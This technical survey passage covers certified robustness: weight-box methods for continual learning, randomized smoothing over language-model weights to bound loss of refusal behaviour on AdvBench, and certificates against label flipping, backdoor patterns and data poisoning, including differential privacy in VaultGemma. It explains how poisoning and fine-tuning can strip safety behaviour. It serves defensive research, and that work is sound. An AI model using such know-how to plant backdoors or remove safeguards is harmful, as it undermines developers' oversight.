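Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker show another way to get guarantees from reused data. They bound how much the loss could change if someone replaced one training example. If replacing any single example changes the loss only slightly, then performance on the training set is close to performance on the population. This method might extend to the search for a box, but their certificates concern ordinary training. Their main theorem also bounds the gap on average over possible training sets, not for a developer's particular set.

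### InterContiNet and its shrinking boxes

Researchers first trained networks inside weight boxes to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which starts with a large box and shrinks it.

For each task, InterContiNet first trains the centre of the box as usual. It then fixes the centre, sets every interval as wide as the previous task's box allows, and narrows them until enough training examples are certified to meet a threshold. In one test on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With a threshold of 95%, its accuracy on that task was guaranteed to stay above 95% of 95.3%, or about 90.5%. Each new box lies inside the last, so later training can't break the guarantee.

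Wołczyk and colleagues split the ten MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each and tested three versions of the problem. The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and learning without forgetting (LwF) give no guarantee. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and LwF trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs.

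| What the network must do | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two digits apart, knowing which task they come from | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Pick one of two labels, without knowing the task | 76.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% |
| Identify the digit among all ten | 18.9% | 49.4% | 40.7% |

InterContiNet is competitive here, with thresholds of 80% or 90%. For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, however, Wołczyk and colleagues set the threshold to 10%. This guarantee is nearly worthless where the network had only two classes, because guessing would be right half the time.

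Researchers disagree about whether the boxes collapse. Wołczyk and colleagues tracked the sum of the interval widths and found room for learning even at their strictest setting. They also trained a network on 20 tasks in a row, and it could still learn the last ones, but that test used a threshold of 5%, which does little to force the box to shrink. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reran the method on their own digit tasks and report that it was highly prone to collapse. They also report that the learning rate for the interval widths had to range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰ between settings, and they blame loose interval bounds. When the bounds are loose, shrinking the box until it passes can leave almost no room for updates.

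InterContiNet has other limitations as a way to produce certificates. It stops shrinking the weight intervals based on a running average over recent batches rather than a complete check, and its guarantee applies only to the training set. It also can't handle batch normalisation, a common component that rescales values using statistics from the data, because those statistics change with the data even if every weight stays in its interval.

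In *HINT*, Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) tried to make the boxes easier to train. They define a small box in a space with far fewer dimensions, and a second network, the hypernetwork, converts it into intervals for the main network's weights. This works on larger datasets, but the hypernetwork keeps changing as it learns new tasks. A penalty discourages it from changing the intervals for old tasks, but the penalty is computed at only three points in each old box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it has no hard limit on these changes and so isn't strictly sound.

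### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran the same three versions of the five-task MNIST problem, with one odd and one even digit per task. They repeated each test 100 times on a network with two small convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. On the hardest version, where the network has to identify the digit among all those seen so far, their method was competitive with EWC and LwF and gave a lower bound on accuracy. Its results improved when it kept up to 15,000 old examples, and it then beat a standard method that also replays old data. However, each new search drew only 200 examples per task. With a fresh sample of that size, the lower bound at 99% confidence would be about 10.7 points below the measured accuracy.

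The search for the box was fairly quick, taking 13 of the 43 seconds needed to train on two digit-recognition tasks. Ordinary training took 16 seconds and InterContiNet took 70.

For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18 on the first task, then froze it and updated only the classification head. The results were similar to those for digits. In the version with two labels and no information about the task, the method was more accurate than its competitors, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the uncertified methods' measured accuracy. This gap is normal because the guarantee must hold for even the worst model in the box.

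The language-model experiments used five embedding models, including ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. The researchers froze these models and trained a single linear layer on their outputs to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments. They computed a box for that layer, then trained it on five other hate-speech datasets while keeping its weights inside the box. The method certified non-trivial accuracy on Jigsaw in every case. Accuracy on the new dataset sometimes fell slightly, and sometimes matched or beat a baseline trained with EWC. A similar test adapted an English sentiment classifier to other languages and also produced non-trivial guarantees.

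The certificates in these experiments cover only a linear layer that takes a frozen model's output as input, not the internal weights of any language model. They protect classification accuracy and don't address whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A single linear layer is also the easiest case for interval propagation, because each class has its own weights and the check on each example is exact.

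The hate-speech guarantees use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts. This prevents a classifier from scoring well by calling everything harmless, but it makes the sampling correction larger. Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out texts are hateful. Correcting each class separately, with 99% confidence overall, lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 16 percentage points on hateful texts and 5 on harmless ones, or 11 on average.

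### Why early layers freeze and large boxes can disappoint

In a deeper network, a box of weights can satisfy the same conditions while allowing almost no change to the early layers. Interval bounds grow as they pass through each layer, so the search gains more volume for the same loss of certainty by widening the intervals around later weights.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that an interval of width αᵢ for weight i adds about cᵢαᵢ to the uncertainty in the output, and that the specification allows a total uncertainty of B. With p weights, the volume is largest when

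αᵢ = B / (p · cᵢ)

Every weight then uses an equal share of the allowance, so with a million weights, each gets a millionth. Weights with a larger effect on the bound get narrower intervals. In the earlier example, where each layer multiplied the bound by ten, a weight five layers further from the output would get an interval 100,000 times narrower.

Some early weights may really be this sensitive, but interval propagation overestimates the values of cᵢ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore expect the early layers of sufficiently deep networks to become effectively frozen.

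Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. In the two-weight example, the search could have returned a box where a is between 0.87 and 1.5 and b is between 0.58 and 1. This box has the same area as the original and is just as safe, but it contains the proposed update a = 1.4, b = 0.9, which the original excludes. The specification for the old task gives no reason to prefer either box.

A related problem appeared on MNIST. The box kept growing for 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. Later boxes seemed to gain volume from weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task became almost fixed. The method therefore saves copies of the box as it grows. After an update, the developer can choose the saved box nearest to the new weights or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

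Information about the next task helps much more. In a test with two digit tasks, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 0.20 accuracy on the second task. The researchers then used a small amount of data from that task to estimate which weights it would need. When they fixed the other 82.5% of weights and let the search widen the box only for the rest, accuracy rose to about 0.73. Using only the old task's data to choose which weights to fix gave 0.39 at best. These are averages over 15 runs that varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.18 for the best results with next-task data. Accuracy fell below 0.1 when 95% of the weights were fixed.

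The guarantee for the old task holds even if the forecast about the new one is wrong, though the box is then less useful. But a company that releases a model for general use can't collect data for every task its users might have.

### Guarantees for every state or input

The certificates above concern average accuracy. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same search to protect an agent's behaviour in every dangerous situation it could meet in a small world. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to rewards.

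SafeAdapt labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state. A program then lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe. The specification is that the agent's top-scoring action is safe in every listed state. Because the list is complete, the certificate needs no sampling correction.

The condition that the top-scoring action is safe has no useful gradient, so the search uses the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, a total above M/(1 + M) guarantees that the top-scoring action is safe. For example, with three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 0.75. Above it, the safe actions average more than 0.25 and the unsafe one has less than 0.25, so a safe action must score highest. An agent can also be safe below the threshold, so the test is sound but not complete.

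Anisimov and colleagues ran tests in two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. The holes or apples are in different places in the second task. The table shows averages over ten runs after training on the second task. A "dangerous state" is one in which at least one action is unsafe.

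| World and training method | Dangerous states handled safely, old task | Episodes without a violation, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
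| Poisoned Apple 5×5, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

In Poisoned Apple, the uncertified agents never ate a poisoned apple on the old task, but they would have chosen the wrong action in some states they didn't visit. Checking only the episodes they played would have missed this. On a larger 8×8 lake, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old task, but its average reward on the new one fell to 0.88, compared with 1.00 for the other methods.

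The guarantee covers the old holes but not the new ones. It assumes that the agent always takes its top-scoring action and that the world is small enough for a program to list all its dangerous states. The agents were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons.

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, protect properties that cover infinitely many inputs, such as "no small change to this image alters its class". When a verifier proves such a property, they keep the limits it computed for every neuron in every layer. If each layer of the retrained network still maps its recorded input limits into its recorded output limits, the old proof remains valid. Each layer can be checked separately, without verifying the whole network again.

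During retraining, Pham and Sun's method adds a few examples from the protected inputs and penalises weight changes that would break the recorded limits. If a limit breaks anyway, the method tries to relax it without losing the proof, or adjusts the weights to restore it. In tests on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, image recognition and census data, the method preserved every verified property, while ordinary continual learning often lost some. But Pham and Sun promise only to preserve properties for as long as possible, so a developer has to check the certificates after each retraining. With a precomputed safe region, the developer only has to check that the new weights lie inside it.

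## Guarantees from adding random noise to weights or training

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the weights or the training data and averages the results. This average provably changes slowly as the weights or data change, even when the network's own output changes abruptly. Interval methods bound the effect of weight changes layer by layer, and their bounds tend to loosen through the layers. Randomised smoothing only requires running the model, not analysing its layers, so researchers can apply it to all the weights of a language model at once.

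### Why an average over noise can't fall quickly

Let S(θ) be any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Smoothing gives every weight its own random shift from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and takes the average score over all such shifts. Call this average p. If someone then changes the weights by an amount of length r, the new average is at least

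Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose a model has one weight, and it refuses a request (S = 1) when the weight is below 1 and complies (S = 0) otherwise. Raising the weight from 0.9 to 1 changes the score from 1 to 0. Averaged over noise with σ = 0.1, the score falls gradually instead, from 0.84 at a weight of 0.9 to 0.5 at 1 and 0.16 at 1.1. These values match the formula exactly, so no tighter formula could hold for every possible score.

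The same reasoning works for billions of weights. The noisy copies of a model form a cloud around θ, and changing the weights by r moves the whole cloud by r. The old and new clouds overlap, so if the average score is high over the old cloud, the score can't be low everywhere in the new one. The average falls most when a flat boundary separates the good models from the bad ones and the cloud moves away from the good side. This worst case reduces to the one-weight example, so the same formula applies. The argument covers every possible arrangement of good and bad models, so it doesn't depend on how the network's layers produce the actual arrangement.

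Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so researchers test many noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit for p. The certificate therefore holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

### Basins and cliffs in language models

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to the weights of language models. The researchers first moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights in random directions, and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The safety test, AdvBench, is a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. As the weights moved further, scores hardly changed at first and then collapsed, a shape the researchers call a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score was 0.88 at the original weights, 0.86 when a typical weight moved by 0.002 and 0.80 at 0.003.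 It dropped to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

They also used gradients to search for the most damaging direction. Every model lost all the tested abilities at the smallest step they plotted along that direction.

Both results can be true because random noise moves the weights very little along any particular direction. For 7 billion weights, noise with σ = 0.003 has a total length of about 251, but it typically moves the weights only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. The rest is spread over billions of other directions, most of them harmless. Because the noise reaches a distance of only about σ in each direction, smoothing can certify changes only on roughly that scale.

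Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights towards those of its developers' further-trained version, safety held up much as it did in random directions. The basin was narrower in the direction of a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions. Ten steps of training on AdvBench gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived. Chen and colleagues conjecture that benign fine-tuning does no more harm than random noise, but the Alpaca result suggests this depends on how closely the new data resemble the old.

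### A certified radius of 0.0038

In their worked example, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and report that Qwen2.5-7B's average safety score under this noise is at least 0.9. The table shows the formula's results for these two values.

| Length of the weight change | Guaranteed average safety score |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.002 | 73% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.0038 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

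The guarantee falls to 50% when the weight change has a length of about 0.0038, which is roughly 65,000 times shorter than the noise. Spread evenly over 7 billion weights, a change of this length would move each one by about 0.00000005. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format in which the smallest possible change to a weight of 0.02 is about 0.00012. About 1,000 such changes would together reach the length at which the guarantee falls to 50%.

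Chen and colleagues list a guaranteed region of 0.01, where their formula guarantees a score of only 2% if the starting average is 0.9. They describe the guarantee as loose, and every fine-tuning run they measured ended outside this region. The paper gives inconsistent values for the noise level σ. The main text uses 0.003, but an appendix describes a test at 0.01 and in one place gives the chosen value as 0.03. The radius is proportional to σ, so even σ = 0.03 would raise it only to 0.038.

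More testing would not help much either. The appendix describes 100,000 trials and a 99% confidence level. Even if the model had answered safely in every trial, the proven average would be only about 0.99995, and the guarantee would fall to 50% at a radius of about 0.012. A much larger radius needs much more noise. With an average score of 0.9, a radius of 1 requires σ of about 0.78, 260 times the level in the worked example.

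The certificate applies only if someone adds fresh noise to the weights after fine-tuning. As with projection into a safe region, someone who has downloaded the weights can skip this step.

The guarantee also applies to the average score of the noisy copies, not to each copy. If the average is 0.9, up to 20% of the copies could still score 0.5 or lower. Chen and colleagues report that a single copy usually gives similar results to the average, and they support this with a theorem that requires the score to change smoothly with the weights. A score that counts safe and unsafe answers changes in jumps, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

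Finally, the score is an average over a single benchmark, so the certificate doesn't protect any particular request or cover requests outside AdvBench.

The formula limits both how much fine-tuning can improve a skill and how much it can reduce one. If r equals σ, an old skill with an average score of 0.9 can't fall below 0.61, and a new one that starts at 0.5 can't rise above 0.84. Chen and colleagues see this as encouraging, because the possible gain on a new task exceeds the possible loss on an old task that the model already does better. But these are only limits, and a particular update could cause the full loss without any gain.

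### Making the basin wider

If the radius grows with σ, a developer could try to train a model that tolerates more noise. To do this, Chen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights before computing each gradient, then apply the update to the noise-free weights. They tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model with 127 million weights, from scratch with σ = 0.01.

At the original weights, the noise-trained model had a loss of 3.11, slightly worse than the normally trained model's 3.05. Moving the weights by about 0.035 each raised the noise-trained model's loss to 3.52 and the normal model's to 7.41. The normal model reached a loss of 3.52 at a movement of about 0.018, so noise training roughly doubled the tolerance to weight changes by this measure. Noise training also reduced forgetting in a longer training run, where fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss on the original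 type of text by 0.40 for the noise-trained model and 0.55 for the normal one.

Larger models seem to have wider basins without special training. The basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight version, and the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, hardly had one. Chen and colleagues suggest that this trend could eventually bring all fine-tuning inside the guaranteed region. They rely partly on a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which learning a new task takes vanishingly small weight changes. They accept that the theory doesn't describe current models, and they haven't tested noise training on a large model. Doubling σ only doubles the radius, so improvements of the size seen so far would leave the radius below 0.01.

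### Watermarks that survive small changes

Researchers first used smoothing over weights to protect ownership of models. A company can watermark a network by training it to give strange answers to a secret set of trigger images, such as photographs with text pasted over them. If a suspicious model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. A thief would try to remove the watermark by changing the weights, just as someone might try to remove a language model's refusals.

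Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a watermark survives any sufficiently small change to the model's weights. The owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the suspicious model, measures each copy's accuracy on the trigger images, and takes the median. If a thief changes the weights by r, the new median can't be lower than the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the accuracies of the original model's noisy copies, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With r = σ, this is the 16th percentile. The owner can therefore calculate the guarantee before anyone steals the model, by sorting the accuracies of its noisy copies.

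Bansal and colleagues used ResNet-18, a much larger network than exact methods could handle. An earlier exact method for finding the smallest change that removes a watermark had handled only a network with 150 hidden neurons. With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy on trigger images with pasted text was 100% up to a radius of 0.6, 93% at 0.8, 51% at 1 and 5% at 1.2. On MNIST, it was 95% at 0.4 and 3% at 0.8.

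The watermark lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. Raising σ to 1.2 increased the guarantee at a radius of 1 from 51% to 98% but lowered ordinary accuracy further, to 84.2%.

These radii are hundreds of times larger than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, but they aren't directly comparable because the networks differ in the number and typical size of their weights. A better measure is how much damage a change of the same length can do. Bansal and colleagues searched for harmful changes to a CIFAR-10 model and found one of length 1 that cut its ordinary accuracy to 67%, and one of length 1.8 that cut it to 8%, no better than guessing. By this measure, a certified radius of 1 is substantial, though fine-tuning at a low learning rate moves the weights farther than that within half a pass through the data.

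Outside the radius, the watermark survived some attacks but not others. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the noisy copies still gave the expected answer to every trigger image. But when the attacker retrained the model on its own predicted labels, with a penalty that pushed the weights further from their original values, accuracy on the trigger images under noise fell to zero.

### Noise on training labels

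The smoothing argument works for any function, including one that takes a training set, trains a model on it and returns a prediction. In that case, the noise is added to the training set. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses this to protect classifiers from an adversary who changes training labels, for example by marking spam as legitimate email.

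For a task with two classes, imagine flipping each training label at random with probability q, training a classifier on the result and recording its prediction for one test example. The smoothed classifier gives whichever answer is more likely over all the random flips. If that answer has probability p, no adversary can change it by flipping r labels or fewer, where

r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q)))

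rounded down. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.9, so the certificate doesn't cover even one flip. With q = 0.4 it covers 19, but then 40% of the labels are wrong on average, and few predictions will stay at p = 0.99.

Estimating p by sampling would require training thousands of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by freezing the feature extractor (the part that turns an image or text into a list of numbers) and training only a linear classifier by least squares. The classifier's output is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on those labels. A standard inequality bounds the probability that random label flips push this sum across the decision threshold, so the certificate needs no sampling and holds with certainty.

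This also permits much larger budgets than sampling could. One of their experiments used Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, with q = 0.0001, so most random draws flip no labels. For the formula above to certify 23 flips, the less likely answer must have a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵. The inequality can establish a bound this small, which no number of trials could. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision arithmetic for these calculations, which became too slow for even smaller values of q.

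On Dogfish, the smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81.3% of test images against 23 flipped labels. An attack with the same number of flips could change over 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, certified accuracy was 50% against 175 flips and stayed above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing, for up to 427 flips. These guarantees hold even if the adversary flips different labels for each test image, which makes them harder to achieve than guarantees against one fixed set of flips.

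The approach also gave certificates on handwritten digits and on 25,000 film reviews, where ordinary accuracy was about 79%. The protection lowers accuracy on clean data. Rosenfeld and colleagues report 94.5% for a smoothed classifier that tells the digits 1 and 7 apart, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one. The certificate covers only the final linear layer, so the feature extractor must be trained without labels or on data whose labels the adversary couldn't change.

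### Noise on training images

An attacker who plants a backdoor changes the training images as well as their labels. In *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the defender trains many networks, adding fresh Gaussian noise to all the training images each time, and combines their predictions by vote. Each network trains on a noisy copy of the whole dataset, whereas some other methods train each network on its own part of the data.

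The certificate limits the combined size of the planted patterns. If the attacker adds patterns δ₁, δ₂, … to the training images, the prediction stays the same as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) < R

where R depends on how clearly the winning class leads the vote. A pattern of length 0.1 added to 100 images has a combined length of 1. The attacker can therefore use up the radius with a few strong patterns or with many faint ones. As Weber and colleagues define the goal, the comparison is with a network trained on the same labels without the patterns, so the certificate doesn't cover the effect of false labels.

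They tested patterns of length 0.1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pattern of this length that changes one pixel changes it by a tenth of the range from black to white. They counted only test images on which the backdoor had fooled an ordinary network, so an ordinary network scores 0%. The ranges cover three kinds of pattern.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy with RAB | Certified accuracy on backdoored images | Measured accuracy on backdoored images |
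|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93% | 23–24% | 40–41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 24–25% | 43% |
| ImageNette (photographs of ten types of object) | 92% | 9–16% | 30–39% |

These certificates cover a minority of the images even for very faint patterns, partly because RAB must train a new network for every sample of noise. This makes it impractical to run the huge numbers of trials that are possible with a fixed model. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by comparing it with the most similar training images, Weber and colleagues can calculate the vote exactly without sampling. But these classifiers are poor at recognising raw images, and their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 2%.

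### Differential privacy as a poisoning certificate

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a trained model from revealing the data of any one person. The training procedure M must be random, and changing one training example must hardly alter the probability of any outcome. In the definition that Sosnin and colleagues use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example and any set O of possible outcomes,

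P(M(A) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ O) + δ

Here ε limits how much one example can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. The usual training method limits the length of each example's gradient, sums the gradients in a batch, and adds Gaussian noise to the total to hide any single example's contribution.

This also limits poisoning. Let O be the set of models that violate the specification. If training on clean data gives such a model with probability b, then training with one altered example does so with probability at most e^ε · b, ignoring δ. Altering a second example multiplies the bound by e^ε again, and after k examples it is

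e^(kε) · b

One proof covers every specification, and the altered examples can be arbitrarily unusual. But the factor grows quickly. With ε = 1 and k = 10, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If clean training fails 1% of the time, the bound on the probability of failure is 220, which is vacuous. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% with ten altered examples, clean training would have to fail less than once in 2 million runs. Establishing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take more than 6 million training runs with no failures.

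Developers have now trained language models this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights, trained with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens (fragments of text), and the 13 trillion training tokens fill roughly 13 billion such sequences.

VaultGemma's guarantee was designed to protect privacy, but it also limits how much poisoned sequences can raise the probability of an unacceptable model. With ε = 2, each added sequence multiplies the bound on that probability by about 7.4. If clean training produced an unacceptable model 1% of the time, the bound would be 7% after one poisoned sequence, 55% after two and over 100% after three. If clean training produced one once in a million runs, the bound would be 16% after six sequences and over 100% after seven.

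Even if clean training never failed, the δ terms would add up to more than 100% at 13 sequences. Combining steps this way gives a loose bound, and analyzing the noise directly could raise the budget several times, but it would still be tiny compared with 13 billion sequences.

In practice the budget is even smaller. VaultGemma's accounting treats blanking out a sequence as one step, so replacing one sequence with another takes two. The training data can also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so a single poisoned web page could use up the whole budget. Nobody knows b for VaultGemma either, because it is a probability over repeated training runs and a single run used 2,048 specialised chips.

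The privacy guarantee also lowers the model's quality. Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that a higher percentage of VaultGemma's factual claims were wrong than for any ordinary Gemma model tested.

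Private training doesn't automatically strengthen other certificates. When Weber and colleagues used differentially private networks in RAB, certified accuracy did not improve significantly.

The growth of e^(kε) is a more basic obstacle when strangers fine-tune a model, because they usually choose all the data, which makes k the size of the whole dataset. With 100 examples, keeping the factor below 2 requires ε below 0.007. Replacing the entire dataset with any other could then at most double the probability of any outcome, so the procedure could hardly learn anything useful from the examples.

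## Bounding every model that altered training data could produce

Differential privacy limits how far altered data can shift the probability of a bad model, but it requires noise during training. Sosnin and colleagues developed Abstract Gradient Training, which needs no noise. It follows an ordinary training run and keeps a weight box that, at every update, contains all the weights that permitted changes to the data could have produced. The final box is the set V in the chain Reach(D, k) ⊆ V ⊆ R, and a developer can check it against a specification with the methods for weight boxes.

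### How the box follows training

The box starts with no width, because the adversary can't change the starting weights. Each update then has four steps:

1. For every example in the batch, bound the network's output over all the weights in the box, using interval propagation and CROWN.
2. Carry these limits backwards through the network, as ordinary training does to compute gradients. This gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the example's gradient.
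3. Assume that the adversary has altered the k examples in the batch that would do the most damage, and average the gradient limits over the batch.
4. Move the box, using the learning rate α:

new lower limit = old lower limit − α · (highest average gradient)

new upper limit = old upper limit − α · (lowest average gradient)

In the third step, the method bounds each example's gradient twice, once for the unaltered data and once across all permitted alterations. The gap between the two upper limits is the most an adversary could add to the gradient's upper limit by altering that example. The method adds up the k largest gaps in the batch to get the highest average gradient, and does the same with the lower limits to get the lowest.

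To save computation, the method picks the k worst examples separately for each weight. Suppose altering example A would push one weight the furthest, and altering example B would push another the furthest. An adversary who can alter only one example has to choose between them, but the box allows for both. Sosnin and colleagues note that no real attack could produce the worst case for every weight at once.

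### Two updates by hand

A variant of the earlier one-weight example illustrates these steps. The model is again f(x, θ) = θx, now with four training examples, each with input 1 and label 1. Training starts from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, and every batch contains all four examples. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for an example with label y is θ − y. The adversary may change one label to any value between 0 and 2.

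At θ = 0, the three unaltered examples each have a gradient of −1, and the altered one can have any gradient from −2 to 0, so the average lies between −1.25 and −0.75. Subtracting half of this average from θ puts the weight in [0.375, 0.625], which is exactly the range the adversary can reach.

When the second update starts, θ could be anywhere in that box. The unaltered examples now have gradients between −0.625 and −0.375, and the altered one has a gradient between −1.625 and 0.625. The average gradient is between −0.875 and −0.125, so the new box is [0.4375, 1.0625].

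The weight can't actually reach either end of this box. The update formula simplifies to

θ(new) = 0.5 · θ + 0.5 · (average label)

and the average label lies between 0.75 and 1.25. The true range after two updates is therefore [0.5625, 0.9375]. As before, the interval calculation treats the two appearances of θ as unrelated, so the upper limit of 1.0625 combines a starting weight of 0.625 with the gradient of a weight at 0.375.

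| Updates | Box | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.4375 to 1.0625 | 0.5625 to 0.9375 |
| 3 | 0.28 to 1.47 | 0.66 to 1.09 |
| 10 | −13.2 to 15.2 | 0.75 to 1.25 |

Each real update halves the existing width of the true range and adds 0.25 for the adversary's influence, so the range never gets wider than 0.5. The box instead grows by half its width plus the same 0.25 at each update. Even if every later batch were unaltered, the box would still grow by half each time.

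In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) trace this growth to interval subtraction, which adds the widths of the two intervals, so a box updated this way can never shrink. They also show that training starts to diverge once the box contains the weights that training is converging towards, because the gradient could then point either way and the two limits move apart. In the example, this happens at the third update, when the lower limit falls back from 0.4375 to 0.28.

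### Replacing examples instead of adjusting them

A finite box is enough in this example because the altered label has to stay between 0 and 2. If the adversary could replace the training example with anything, a label of one million would move the weight to about 125,000 in a single update, and no finite box could contain every possible weight.

To cover arbitrary replacements, the developer has to clip gradients during training. Every entry of every example's gradient that lies outside the range from −κ to κ gets cut back to the nearer end of that range. Replacing k examples in a batch of b can then add at most kκ to the total, and

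highest average gradient = (sum of the b − k highest upper limits + kκ) / b

In the one-weight example, clipping at κ = 2 gives a first box of [0.125, 0.625], and clipping at κ = 1 gives [0.25, 0.5]. A lower κ reduces how far the adversary can move the weight, but it also shrinks the gradients of genuine examples that could still teach the model a lot. Sosnin and colleagues found this kind of trade-off between certified accuracy and accuracy on clean data.

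Bounded alterations need no such change, so the method can certify a training procedure that a developer already uses. The same is true when the adversary can only remove examples, because removal can't introduce a huge gradient. The highest average is then the average of the b − k highest upper limits. Sosnin and colleagues apply the removal-only version to requests to delete personal data from a trained model.

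### A budget for each batch

The budget k applies to each batch, and all the alterations could fall in the same batch, so a guarantee for the whole dataset holds only for up to k alterations in total.

One of the experiments split about 2.05 million records of household electricity use into 205 batches of 10,000. With k = 100, the box grows as if the adversary had altered 100 records in every batch, or 20,500 in total. But an adversary who can choose where the alterations go needs only 101 of them, all in one batch, to fall outside the guarantee.

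Sosnin and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee for an adversary who doesn't know the order of the data. If someone alters 0.5% of the electricity records, or about 10,250, and the developer then shuffles the full dataset at random, each batch contains 50 altered records on average. The chance that any batch contains more than 100 is below one in a million. The certificate for k = 100 then covers all 10,250 alterations with very high probability, as long as the adversary can't influence the shuffling.

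### What Abstract Gradient Training has certified

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the two image tasks where they fine-tuned an existing network, they froze the convolutional layers and trained only fully connected ones.

| Task | Batch size | Passes through the data | Seconds per update, certified | Seconds per update, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
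| Recognising MNIST digits | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Detecting abnormal retinal scans | 6,000 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Predicting steering angles | 10,000 | 2 | 53 | 42 |

The extra computation is modest, except on the retinal scans, where certified training took almost ten times as long. The training runs are very short and use very large batches. On MNIST, one batch held the entire training set, so three passes produced only three updates. Sosnin and colleagues say that non-vacuous guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes than usual. Larger batches reduce the altered examples' influence on each update, and with fewer updates the box grows less.

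The electricity network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and about 650 weights. Its guaranteed error rose when the adversary could alter more records or alter each one further, and when the researchers made the network wider or deeper. A higher learning rate made the network learn faster, but it also made the bounds loosen faster. Some tests allowed small changes to all 10,000 records in a batch. No useful guarantee would be possible if the adversary could replace all those records outright.

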